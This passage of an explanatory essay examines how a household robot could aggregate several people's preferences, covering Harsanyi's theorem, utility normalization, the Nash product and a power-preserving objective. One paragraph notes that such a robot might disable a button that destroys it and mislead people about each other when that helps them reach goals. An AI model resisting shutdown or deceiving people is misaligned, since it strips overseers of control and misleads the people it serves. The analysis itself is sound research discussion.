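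Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use supporting lines in the other direction, from a policy to its weights, for a robot that serves several principals. If nobody can change a policy to benefit one person without harming another, its point lies on the outer edge of the convex set, so a supporting line passes through it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights. The argument assumes only that the robot can randomise between policies, and nothing about the robot's own preferences.

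However, it gives weights for only one set of options at a time. Suppose the robot makes curry on Monday, as if Ana's weight were 0.9, and pizza on Tuesday, as if Ben's were 0.9. Neither choice is wasteful on its own day. But if utilities add up across days, each housemate gets a total of 0.55, while two days of soup would have given each 0.90. This can't happen if the robot itself maximises expected utility over two-day plans as well as single dinners, because that premise fixes one pair of weights for every choice.

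Harsanyi's proof relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. This assumption fails for housemates who share one dinner. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves the result without it, using a separating hyperplane, which replaces the line when there are more than two people.

### Objectives that can leave everyone worse off

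Suppose the robot can either divide Saturday between the housemates, which gives each a utility of 4, or toss a coin and spend the whole day on the winner, who gets 10 while the other gets 0. Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A robot that maximises the expected minimum utility scores the toss at 0 and the divided day at 4, so it divides the day against both their preferences.

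Any welfare function that favours equality can cause the same failure if the robot applies it to each outcome before averaging over outcomes. Suppose the robot ranks two outcomes equally, one better for Ana and the other better for Ben. It values a fair coin toss between them no more than either outcome, but it places a higher value on a sure option that gives each housemate their average utility across the two. If a sure option gives each of them slightly less than that average, both housemates prefer the toss, but the robot chooses the sure option.

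The robot could instead take the minimum of the two expected utilities, which is 5 for the toss. It would then agree with the housemates, but it would no longer maximise expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser never values a toss more than both of its possible results, whereas this robot would score a day spent on either Ana or Ben at 0 and a toss between them at 5.

A robot can also go wrong by having a preference that no human shares. Suppose a robot prefers to vacuum clockwise, but neither housemate cares about the direction. Both would rather have it cook than sit on its charger. The robot must choose between vacuuming anticlockwise with a tiny chance of cooking instead, and vacuuming clockwise with the same chance of charging instead. Both housemates prefer the anticlockwise option, but if the chance is small enough, the robot picks the clockwise one. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation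 Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this construction to show that a robot that respects strict unanimous preferences must also be indifferent wherever everyone is indifferent.

### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

The best-known objection is to the premise that the group's preferences satisfy expected utility theory. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, considered a good that two people want equally and cannot share. Suppose the robot has one concert ticket and is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben. Expected utility theory then requires it to be indifferent between either of these and tossing a coin to decide. This follows from the independence axiom, under which a preference between two gambles stays the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with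 a third. Many people think the toss is strictly better, because it gives both housemates a chance. Preferring the toss to giving Ana the ticket does not violate unanimity, since Ana would rather have the ticket for certain.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe a court case involving the same intuition. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because lots guard against partiality. A robot that adds utilities can accept that reason. When two totals tie, it may toss a coin, and it should if this stops Ben from resenting favouritism. But it cannot accept a lower total just to make the procedure fairer.

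Epstein and Segal keep the unanimity premise and expected utility for individuals, but replace the group's independence axiom with two other conditions. The first is weaker than independence. If the group is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a gamble that gives them odds of one to two and a gamble with the odds reversed. The second contradicts independence. If the group ranks two options equally, but some people prefer one and others prefer the other, the group must strictly prefer a fair coin toss between them to either option. Epstein and Segal prove that the welfare function must then be quadratic in people's expected utilities, so it can contain their squares and products.

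One example for two people is the product of their expected utilities. If getting the ticket raises a housemate's utility from 1 to 2, giving it to Ana yields a product of 2 × 1 = 2, while tossing a fair coin for it yields 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A robot that maximizes this product would still choose the coin toss if arranging it lowered each housemate's utility by 0.08.

Critics reply that such a robot would never stop tossing. If Ana wins, the robot again has one ticket and two people who want it equally, so another toss should again seem better. Epstein and Segal answer that the robot should judge a second toss as part of the whole plan. A plan to toss a second time if Ana wins the first gives her a one-quarter chance of the ticket and Ben three quarters. That plan scores 1.25 × 1.75, or about 2.19, which is less than the 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, for a single toss, so the robot gives Ana the ticket.

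To reason this way, the robot has to remember the first toss. In another of their examples, two people toss for a unit of health worth 10 and can also share two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to its owner, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss for the health and split the money, which gives each person an expected utility of 7. A planner that forgets the toss will afterwards give all the money to the loser, because the product of the two people's utilities is then 10 × 3, which is more than the 12 × 2 from splitting it. If they foresee this, each expects a utility of only 6.5 instead of 7.

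Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than the biological lottery that has already assigned everyone's talents and circumstances. Epstein and Segal agree that natural luck can count as much as a coin toss. Their condition calls for a toss only between options that the group ranks equally, and earlier luck may mean that the group prefers one of them. Their model does not specify how far back to count luck. Ana and Ben's robot could start from the day it arrived or from their births, and the two may give different answers about the ticket.

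The philosopher John Broome suggested counting fairness as part of the outcome. Losing the ticket in a fair toss is then better for Ben than seeing the robot hand it to Ana, so a robot that adds utilities can prefer the toss. This keeps the theorem's premises intact, but the theorem covers every gamble over outcomes, including an impossible one that gives "Ana wins a fair toss" with certainty.

Other authors have tested how much of the theorem depends on expected utility. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances contradict the independence axiom. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) proved aggregation theorems without assuming expected utility. Their results keep typical features of Harsanyi's view, including indifference to whether people's prospects are equal,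 so giving up expected utility is not enough to accommodate Diamond's coin toss.

The assumption that each human maximises expected utility is also doubtful, partly because some people find options incomparable. Epstein and Segal mention two other reasons, which are experimental evidence against the assumption and the effect of waiting for an outcome. Someone in a military draft lottery has to plan their life before the draw, so the delay itself can matter to them, but the usual formula counts only the final outcomes and their probabilities.

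### Whether the sum measures welfare

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi's utilities represent choices among gambles and can differ from welfare.

Suppose we can measure welfare separately from utility, and each housemate's utility is the square root of their welfare. Ana would then rather have a welfare of 4 for certain than an even chance of 9 or 0, because a utility of 2 is more than an average of 1.5. The robot can give Ana and Ben a welfare of 4 each, or toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 0. Total utility is 4 for the equal option and 3 for the toss, so Harsanyi's robot chooses the equal option. Total welfare is 8 for the equal option and 9 for the toss, so a classical utilitarian would toss the coin. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links attitudes towards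 inequality with attitudes towards risk. If people should be cautious with their own welfare, the robot should give priority to those who have less.

Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, added that even the linear form of the sum depends on our choice to write preferences as expected utilities. If we instead record the squares of the housemates' utilities, the new numbers rank Ana's and Ben's options as before. The robot's objective becomes the sum of the square roots of the recorded numbers, and the robot makes the same choices.

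Harsanyi replied that Sen was disguising utilitarianism with terminology. He saw no point in accepting that a policy should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities while refusing to call them measures of welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had a good reason to resist it. On her account, "welfare" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. She compares it to the size of boxes, where we can often tell which of two is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to length, surface area or volume. If welfare is similarly vague, Harsanyi was entitled to choose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on it.

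Broome gives a similar answer based on what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which states that one gamble is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. If welfare has no scale yet, we can use the hypothesis to define one. If welfare is a quantity we already understand, Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight, because it would make a coin toss between doubling and losing all one's welfare as good as keeping what one has. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still did not find it a compelling moral argument.

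There are also alternatives to this definition. For example, health economists sometimes ask how many years in a poor state of health are as good as one year in good health. If the answer is four, a year in the poor state is worth a quarter of a year in good health. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method assumes each additional year adds the same amount, however long the person has already lived.

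Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi without defining welfare in terms of gambles. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, and suppose this ranking extends to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By the theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of utilities, and it must still follow total welfare for risk-free outcomes. If people's preferences are varied enough, both can hold only if each person's weighted utility is a straight-line function of their welfare, with the same slope for everyone. The square-root example fails this test because total welfare and total utility rank its outcomes differently.

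If people are cautious about their own welfare, a robot that adds up welfare must violate one of Harsanyi's premises. This could happen if designers used satisfaction ratings as the robot's measure of welfare and had it add them up. In the example, such a robot would toss the coin for 9 or 0, although both housemates would rather have 4 for certain.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but does not determine them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof shows what a weight represents. If the robot's utility is 0 when both housemates get their worst outcome and 1 when both get their best, and each housemate's own utilities are scaled in the same way, Ana's weight is the robot's utility for giving her the best outcome and Ben the worst. If the robot is indifferent between that result and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance that both get their best and a 40 per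 cent chance that both get their worst, Ana's weight is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4. Harsanyi's premises also allow any other positive weights that sum to 1.

Harsanyi compared the weights to probabilities. A rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when they have too little evidence to do so objectively. Similarly, a robot that meets the premises acts as if it compared Ana's gains with Ben's. This does not show that the robot's comparison is correct. Equal weights need a further ethical premise, which the next section discusses.

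The weights may also change when people's preferences do. Mongin (1994) notes that Sen wanted a theorem in which the weights stay fixed, while Harsanyi's deals with one list of preferences at a time. If a robot is unsure of Ana's type and its designers apply the theorem separately to her tidy type and her food type, the theorem allows them to give her a weight of 0.5 in one case and 0.9 in the other. Mongin set out to prove a version that covers many possible lists together.

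### The theorem in writing about AI

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that such an AI should put everyone's utilities on a common scale and add them. A separate term for equality would risk a choice that everyone opposes, as when the robot divided its Saturday. A rule that the AI must follow any unanimous preference would prevent this, but according to the post, the AI would then no longer maximise expected utility.

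One commenter described two agents who would fight for control of the universe if no AI were built, each with a 30 per cent chance of winning. One wants to fill the universe with paperclips and the other with staples. If the AI were certain to produce one of these outcomes, the losing agent's chance would fall from 30 per cent to zero, giving that agent a reason to stop the project. A fair lottery would give each a 50 per cent chance. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off must therefore prefer the lottery to either certain outcome, which violates expected utility theory just as Diamond's toss does. This version of the objection does not depend on intuitions about fairness. The agents could toss the coin themselves and then build an AI that serves the winner, and that AI would maximise expected utility. The commenter objected that the agents would then have found the compromise without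 the AI's help.

Another commenter pointed out that the theorem assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. If the AI's objective changed whenever the population did, people would have a reason to create, remove or alter others to shift the total.

*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* applies the theorem to ethics in general and focuses on what it calls "utility legions", large groups of people our actions could benefit. If each member's weight and gain stay the same as the group grows, the group's total weighted gain eventually exceeds any fixed loss to someone else. It is easy to reduce the weight of one person with enormous utilities, but doing this to each member of a large group means counting individuals for less because there are many of them.

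### When people use different probabilities

The supporting-line argument still works when Ana and Ben agree on the odds of a coin toss but disagree about how likely guests are. Critch and Russell calculate each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs, and the achievable pairs of expected utilities still form a convex set. A policy that can't be improved for one person without harming the other therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities.

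But Ana's part of that sum uses a 60 per cent probability of guests, and Ben's uses 20 per cent. A robot with a single probability cannot, in general, treat the sum as its own expected utility, so the premise that it maximises expected utility conflicts with unanimity. Mongin and Pivato describe this as the failure of Harsanyi's theorems to extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where people form their own. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that an AI could use its own, more accurate estimate and respect only the preferences that people would have if they shared it. That would restore the theorem, but the robot might then overrule a preference that Ana and Ben both actually hold.

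## Comparing utilities across humans and choosing a welfare function

Harsanyi's theorem gives the robot a weighted sum of utilities but does not specify the weights. Choosing a weight amounts to choosing a unit, since doubling Ben's weight has the same effect on the total as doubling all of his utilities. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a change in Ben's utility counts the same as a given change in Ana's.

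As we saw with the tidy and food types, the same difficulty arises even if Ana lives alone. Suppose she is type A with probability 0.7 and type B with probability 0.3. Type A values action a at 1 and action b at 0, while type B values a at 0 and b at 1. The robot picks a because its expected utility is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for b. If we multiply type B's utilities by 10, the expected utility of b rises to 3 and the robot picks b instead. Any factor above 7/3 would change the robot's choice in the same way.

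The robot needs to know how much is at stake for each type, and it can't work that out from how each type ranks the options. Giving both types the same range, from 0 to 1, as the example did at first, treats the stakes as equal. Suppose that a is satay and b is soup, that type A slightly prefers satay, and that type B is allergic to peanuts. The robot would then serve satay, because a mild preference and an allergic reaction would each count as 1.

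### The sum, the minimum and the Nash product

Some welfare functions depend less on units than others. Earlier sections used the sum and the minimum. A third option, the Nash product, comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. It multiplies the humans' gains over a fallback outcome, which is what they get if they can't agree. Suppose Ana and Ben's fallback is the robot staying on its charger, which is worth 0 to each of them, and the robot has three possible plans for Saturday.

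| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The first plan has the highest sum, the second the highest minimum and the third the highest product. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 4 leaves his preferences unchanged, but the sums become 1.60, 2.25 and 2.15, so a robot that adds utilities switches to the second plan. The minimums become 0.60, 0.45 and 0.75, so a robot that maximises the minimum switches to the third. Every product quadruples, so the third plan still has the highest.

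The product is unaffected by this because it depends only on percentage changes. Moving from the third plan to the first would raise Ana's gain by a third but cut Ben's by 57 per cent, while moving to the second would raise Ben's gain by 29 per cent but cut Ana's by 40 per cent.

However, the product depends on the fallback. Suppose that, without an agreement, Ben would be half a unit worse off than in the original example. His gains become 0.65, 0.95 and 0.85, the products become 0.65, 0.43 and 0.64, and the robot switches to the first plan, which suits Ana best. Every plan is now a large improvement for Ben, so a further gain for him raises the product by a smaller percentage. Ben therefore gets a worse plan because his bargaining position is weaker, which is reasonable in a model of bargaining but harder to defend as a rule of fairness.

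| Rule | What it needs | What can change without affecting the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Comparable units | Each person's zero, and the size of the common unit |
| Minimum | Comparable levels | Any relabelling of the scale that keeps its order and is the same for everyone, if outcomes are certain |
| Nash product | An agreed fallback outcome | Each person's own unit |

Using the minimum requires being able to judge that Ben at 0.35 is worse off than Ana at 0.75, while using the sum requires only judging whether Ben's gain from a change is larger than Ana's loss.

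The product is the wrong rule for a robot with one human, even though it would make each type's unit irrelevant. The robot would raise each type's utility to the power of that type's probability and multiply the results. In the first example, a and b would then both score zero, and the robot would do best by choosing a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3. This is the same mistake as cleaning on three Saturdays in ten to match the probabilities.

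*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) shows that the sum and the product are more closely related than they look. It starts from a remark by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that we lack an "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. Money would do if every extra pound added the same amount to a person's utility, however much they already had. The paper generalises this idea by defining a unit as a way of changing outcomes such that t units of the change always add t to a person's utility. Several people's utilities are comparable if one such unit works for all of them.

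They then consider a planner who uses only comparisons in that unit, treats everyone alike, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two. Such a planner must add the utilities. But people's preferences may allow more than one unit. If a unit of change adds a fixed amount to each person's expected utility, the planner maximises a sum of expected utilities. If it raises each person's gain over the fallback by a fixed percentage, the planner adds the logarithms of those gains, which ranks options in the same order as multiplying the gains. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people maximise expected utility and their preferences are varied enough, every sum of comparable utilities is one of these two, a sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, or a simple combination of the three.

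This result narrows the choice of unit, but picking one still takes an ethical or practical argument, and different units can lead to different decisions. Sometimes no common unit exists. For example, if Ana and Ben split six robot hours and each cares only about their own share, no change makes both of them better off, so no change can serve as a unit of gain for both.

### Scales from 0 to 1

The best-known proposal rescales each human's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them across humans. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, which the next section covers. The main change lets the group's decision depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another.

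Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. They measure strength of preference with gambles. If Ana is indifferent between soup and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of her best dinner and a 40 per cent chance of her worst, soup is worth 0.6 to her. If pizza is worth 0.4, the strength of her preference for soup over pizza is 0.2. If Ben prefers pizza to soup with the same strength and everyone else is indifferent, the added condition requires the robot to be indifferent too. Choosing soup instead of pizza adds 0.2 times Ana's weight to the total and subtracts 0.2 times Ben's, so the robot is indifferent only if their weights are equal.

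This fills the gap that Harsanyi's theorem left, but choosing how to measure strength is an ethical decision. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar scale for a powerful AI system. The system would learn a model of each human, ask the modelled human to rate possible futures between 0 and 1, and average the ratings across humans. Hibbard compares this to "one person, one vote" and admits that adding subjective values has no rigorous basis. He would do it anyway because he thinks a system that could not combine people's values would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator.

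The main defect of these scales is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose Ana values curry at 10, pizza at 4 and salad at 0, while Ben values curry at 5, pizza at 10 and salad at 0, each in their own units. On a scale from 0 to 1, curry scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and pizza scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the robot makes curry. Now suppose the menu also includes liver, which Ana values at −10 and Ben values at 0. Ana's scale now runs from −10 to 10, which raises pizza to 0.7 for her. Curry still scores 1.5, but pizza scores 1.7, so the robot makes pizza. Ana likes curry and pizza as much as before, but the gap between them on her scale has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.3 only because the menu now includes something she hates.

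Dhillon and Mertens accept this kind of dependence as a consequence of comparing people through their preferences alone. On their view, we can tell how strongly Ana prefers curry to pizza only by comparing both with other options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about putting different utility functions on one scale, notes that a scaling method can avoid this dependence only by ignoring unanimous preferences or making someone a dictator.

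Rescaling for every new choice can also give the robot cyclic preferences. When only two dishes are available, everyone with a preference has a gap of exactly 1 between them, so the robot in effect takes a majority vote. Suppose a third housemate, Cleo, moves in. Ana's order is curry, soup, pizza, Ben's is soup, pizza, curry, and Cleo's is pizza, curry, soup. The robot then chooses curry over soup, soup over pizza, and pizza over curry. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) shows that every method of this kind leads to such cycles if it sets the scale separately for each choice.

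Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend setting the scale once, over all the choices that might arise, each weighted by a fixed prior probability. Adding liver to one menu then makes little difference. The satay example also gives a better result, because a mild liking for satay takes up a small part of type A's range and an allergic reaction takes up a large part of type B's. But somebody has to supply the list of possible choices and their probabilities, and they concede that people will often have little idea where an option falls on such a scale.

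### Equal variance

The range of a person's utilities depends only on their best and worst outcomes. Suppose the robot can make any of ten different dinners. Ana values the five vegetarian ones at 1 and the others at 0. Ben values his favourite, which contains meat, at 1, the one he can't stand at 0, and the other eight at 0.5. The robot has to choose between Ben's favourite and a vegetarian dinner that he values at 0.5. On the scale from 0 to 1, the vegetarian dinner has the higher total utility, 1.5 to 1.

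Most choices between two dinners make no difference to Ben, so he rarely has much influence, even when his favourite is an option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose giving everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The robot does this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The standard deviation is 0.5 for Ana and about 0.22 for Ben. If the robot makes Ben's favourite, Ana now loses 2 and Ben gains about 2.24, so the robot makes it.

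Cotton-Barratt and colleagues developed the method mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, a problem with the same structure as combining several people's utilities. In one of their examples, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If both theories are scaled to the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

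Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge scales by whether each person or theory gets an "equal say", which they define in two ways. The first is geometric. Ana's utilities for n options can be treated as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options lies on the diagonal line where every coordinate is equal, and has no influence on the decision. A person's say is measured by their distance from that line. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities, so an equal say means equal standard deviations. With other measures of distance, it means equal ranges or equal average distances from the median.

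The other argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose one person receives a tiny amount of extra weight before anyone knows what the options are or what the others want. The robot's later decisions will then be slightly better for that person on average. Under certain assumptions about this ignorance, the improvement is the same whoever receives the weight only if everyone's utilities have equal variance. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, we must instead equalise the average utility gap between two options.

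Neither argument rules out other scales, and the authors call their support for equal variance tentative. The method also shares the main defect of the scale from 0 to 1. In the liver example, if the robot sets the scale using only the options on the menu, Ana's preference for curry over pizza falls from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.82, while Ben's preference for pizza stays at about 1.2, so the robot again switches from curry to pizza. Splitting curry into three options, each with a different kind of rice, would also change the variances.

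*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a similar scale. It gives each stakeholder a list of weights for the features of an outcome, rescales each list so that the squares of its weights sum to 1, and then averages the lists. If the features vary independently and by equal amounts, the rescaling gives every stakeholder's utility the same variance. Otherwise, the result depends on how the designers measure each feature. For example, recording a waiting time in days instead of months can change how much say a stakeholder has.

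### Evidence of intensity

Normalizing utilities by range or variance puts everyone on a common scale, but it doesn't show whether one person cares more than another. To learn that, the robot needs evidence that means the same thing for both people.

One way to compare utilities across people is to look at how consistently they choose. Many models of human behaviour assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In a common version, the logarithm of the odds of picking the better option is proportional to the difference in utility. If Ana picks her preferred dinner 88 per cent of the time and Ben picks his 73 per cent of the time, the logarithms are about 2 and 1. Ana may care twice as much, or Ben may be less careful. From their choices alone, the robot can infer only the product of how much each person cares and how carefully they choose.

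An older way to compare utilities is to count the smallest differences that people can notice. Karni and Weymark trace it to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 used a just-noticeable increment of pleasure as the unit for everyone. If Ana can distinguish twenty levels of tidiness between a filthy flat and a spotless one, and Ben can distinguish ten, then the whole range counts twice as much for Ana as for Ben. That might reflect how much she cares about tidiness, or only that she has sharper eyesight.

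Willingness to pay is easier to measure, but an extra pound usually matters less to a richer person. Caradonna and Raines also give an example in which adding up a standard monetary measure of utility ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from adding up utilities in a common unit. Measuring willingness to spend time avoids the problem of unequal wealth. If Ana would do up to 40 minutes of washing-up to get her favourite dinner and Ben would do up to 10 to get his, her preference is four times as strong, provided that a minute of washing-up is equally unpleasant for both.

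Each of these methods needs such a bridging assumption, which is itself a comparison between people. The assumption is easier to accept when it compares possible types of the same person. Suppose Ana would wash up for 5 minutes to have satay instead of soup if she is type A, and for 60 minutes to avoid satay if she is type B. She probably dislikes washing-up about as much whichever type she is. If so, the expected values are 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 minutes for satay and 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes for soup, so the robot serves soup. If Ana and Ben know that the robot uses such evidence, they have a reason to exaggerate, which a later section discusses.

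### The utility monster

Suppose the evidence suggests that Ben gains a hundred times as much as Ana from every hour of the robot's time. A robot that adds their utilities gives Ben all its time. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a being a "utility monster" and argued that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

Capping everyone's range at 1 removes the utility monster. Whether that justifies the cap depends on what the scale is for. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a scale can be a claim about how people's utilities really compare, a fair way to share influence even if some people have more at stake, or a convention for reaching agreement if no true comparison exists. The cap is easiest to defend as a way to share influence fairly. It is implausible as a claim about how strong people's preferences really are, because it also scales down the preferences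 of people with ordinary but urgent needs. For example, if Ana has a migraine and wants silence, while Ben would quite like some music, a scale that covers only those two options treats their preferences as equally strong.

Maximising the minimum utility creates the opposite of a utility monster, a person who is badly off and gets all the robot's help while hardly benefiting from it. Suppose Cleo's utility is 0.1 and each hour of the robot's time raises it by 0.001, while Ana's is 0.5 and each hour would raise it by 0.2. A robot that maximises the minimum spends all six hours on Cleo. Hibbard rejects the minimum partly because some people may stay dissatisfied whatever the system does. Also, if the system counts a dead person's utility as 0, the minimum may stay at 0 whatever it does. If it leaves dead people out, it could raise the minimum by letting the least satisfied person die. Hibbard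 instead puts each rating through a curve that flattens as it rises, then averages the results. This helps people with low ratings without ignoring everyone else, though it can still override a gamble that everyone wants, as the previous section explained.

Multiplying Ben's utilities by a hundred doesn't change which plan has the highest Nash product, but the Nash product gives great influence to anyone whose gains are close to zero. Suppose one plan gives Ana a gain of 0.6 and Ben 0.001, while another gives Ana 0.31 and Ben 0.002. The second has the higher product, so the robot would choose it even though Ana loses almost half of her gain and Ben gains only 0.001 more.

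A monster can also be one of the possible types of a single human. If Ana has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a type with 10,000 at stake, that type outweighs an almost certain type with 1 at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a similar example with a moral theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Even 0.0001 per cent credence in this theory would in effect rule out lying to save billions of people. Fairness is a weaker reason for a cap here, because only one of Ana's possible types exists and the others have no claim to a share of the decision. A better reason is that an enormous utility assigned to an unlikely type may well be a modelling error.

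### Adding up power instead of utility

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids comparing people's preferences by using a robot that doesn't estimate them. The robot instead has a list of goals that each human might have, and tries to keep as many of those goals achievable as it can.

For each goal on Ana's list, the robot estimates the probability that she would achieve it if she had that goal. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get her number of effective options. Two goals that she is certain to achieve count as 2. Four goals that each have probability ½ count as 4 × ¼ = 1, because squaring favours reliable options. Her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of her number of effective options. To combine these numbers across people, the robot adds up one divided by each person's number and tries to keep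 the total low. Someone with few effective options therefore has a large effect on the total.

Suppose Ana and Ben each want either a cooked dinner or a clean flat, and the robot considers both goals equally likely for each of them. The robot can cook without asking, let Ana decide, or toss a coin to choose who decides. If Ana decides, Ben has a probability of ½ of getting his goal, whichever it is, so he has 2 × (½)² = 0.5 effective options. With the coin toss, that probability is ¾ for both Ana and Ben, so each has 2 × (¾)² = 1.125 effective options.

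| Arrangement | Ana's effective options | Ben's effective options | Total to keep low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot always cooks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana decides | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A coin toss picks who decides | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.78 |

By this measure, the coin toss is best. The measure uses only probabilities between 0 and 1, so nobody's utilities need rescaling and nobody can become a utility monster by having enormous ones. Misjudging which dinner Ana wants also can't lead the robot to a wrong decision.

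If the coin toss weren't available, the robot would always cook, since 2 is lower than 2.5. If both housemates happened to want a clean flat, both would prefer to let Ana decide, because she would have the robot clean. The robot would violate the Pareto condition without detecting it. It also treats someone who would quite like dinner the same as someone who badly needs it.

Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last choice between two options. Lower totals are better, and if Ana and Ben have two options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. Cutting Ana to one option raises her part of the total to 1, so no number of extra options for Ben can compensate. This protection fails with three housemates. If each has two options, the total is 1.5, but if Ana drops to one option while Ben and Cleo rise to ten each, it falls to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

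In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive similar formulas from explicit conditions. They show that if the robot first raises each person's number of effective options to the power ξ, it protects one person's last choice against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with two options. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, which protects that choice against gains to only one other person. Protecting it against gains to everyone else would require a ξ of about 3.3 in a house of ten and about 17 in a town of 100,000. With ξ at 17, the robot would attend almost entirely to the people with the fewest options. The designers still have to decide how to trade one person's interests against another's, but they do it by choosing ξ instead of a unit of utility.

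The approach needs other assumptions too. Designers must supply the list of possible goals, and a longer list can give someone more apparent power. If the list distinguishes eight dinners but only two states of the flat, opening the kitchen counts for more than opening the broom cupboard. The robot also needs a model of people's habits, social norms and mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot decides how many options to put on a menu, using a model in which people choose less reliably from longer menus. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings, it offers about six options if a parameter for human rationality is 2, and about nineteen if the parameter is 3. Someone also has to define who counts as human.

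Some of the robot's predicted behaviour is useful. It would make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, so that people can plan around it, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. But it might also disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if someone pressed the button. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach more goals. So far, the robot has been tested only with one human in a small simulated grid. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way, without knowing that the human wanted to get to the other side. Because only one human was involved, the experiment could not test how the robot divides power between people.

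In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the robot learns about people's goals and weights each goal by its probability. Such a robot could learn that both housemates want a clean flat and act on that knowledge. But reaching a goal would still count as 1 for everyone, so the robot would need separate evidence to weigh Ana's migraine differently from Ben's wish for music.

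## What can be decided from rankings and choices alone

Almost every rule in the previous section needs utilities, but a robot usually sees only choices or comparisons. If Ana picks curry over soup, the robot learns that she prefers curry but not how strongly. It could not learn that even from her ranking of every dish.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn several people's rankings into one. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two humans. Applied to a robot, Arrow's conditions are:

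- The rule works for every combination of rankings that the humans might have.
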